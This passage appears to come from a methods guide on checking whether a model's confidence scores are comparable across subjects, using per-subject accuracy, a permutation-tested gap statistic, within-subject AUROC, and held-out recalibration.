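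For equal meaning, the user takes the ratings from one condition and works out the accuracy at each score in each subject, merging neighbouring scores where there are too few answers. If 92% of 80 geography answers scored 90 are right but only 74% of 70 medical ones are, the gap of 18 points is three times its standard error, and chance is an unlikely explanation. To summarise all the gaps in one number, let $r_{sk}$ be the accuracy at score $s$ in subject $k$, $r_s$ the accuracy at that score over all subjects, and $n_{sk}$ the number of answers:

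$$G = \sum_s \sum_k \frac{n_{sk}}{N}\,\lvert r_{sk} - r_s\rvert$$

Even perfectly comparable scores will give a $G$ above zero, because small groups vary by chance. Repeatedly shuffling the subject labels among answers with the same score and recalculating $G$ each time, for a thousand shuffles, shows how large $G$ would be by chance. If the examples make scores comparable across subjects, the excess over this level should be smaller with examples than without them.

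To check whether the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, the user computes AUROC within each subject and then across all subjects. A high overall AUROC with low values within subjects means that the scores mostly separate easy subjects from hard ones. To test the ranking within a question, the user adds one plausible wrong answer to each question the model got right and checks how often the right answer scores higher.

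If the test leads to separate recalibration curves, the user should fit them on half of the answers and check them on the other half. The user should also repeat the whole test when the model changes. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that confidence methods trained on earlier versions of a model fell short on selected contrast questions from later versions, even when calibration on the full set looked optimal.
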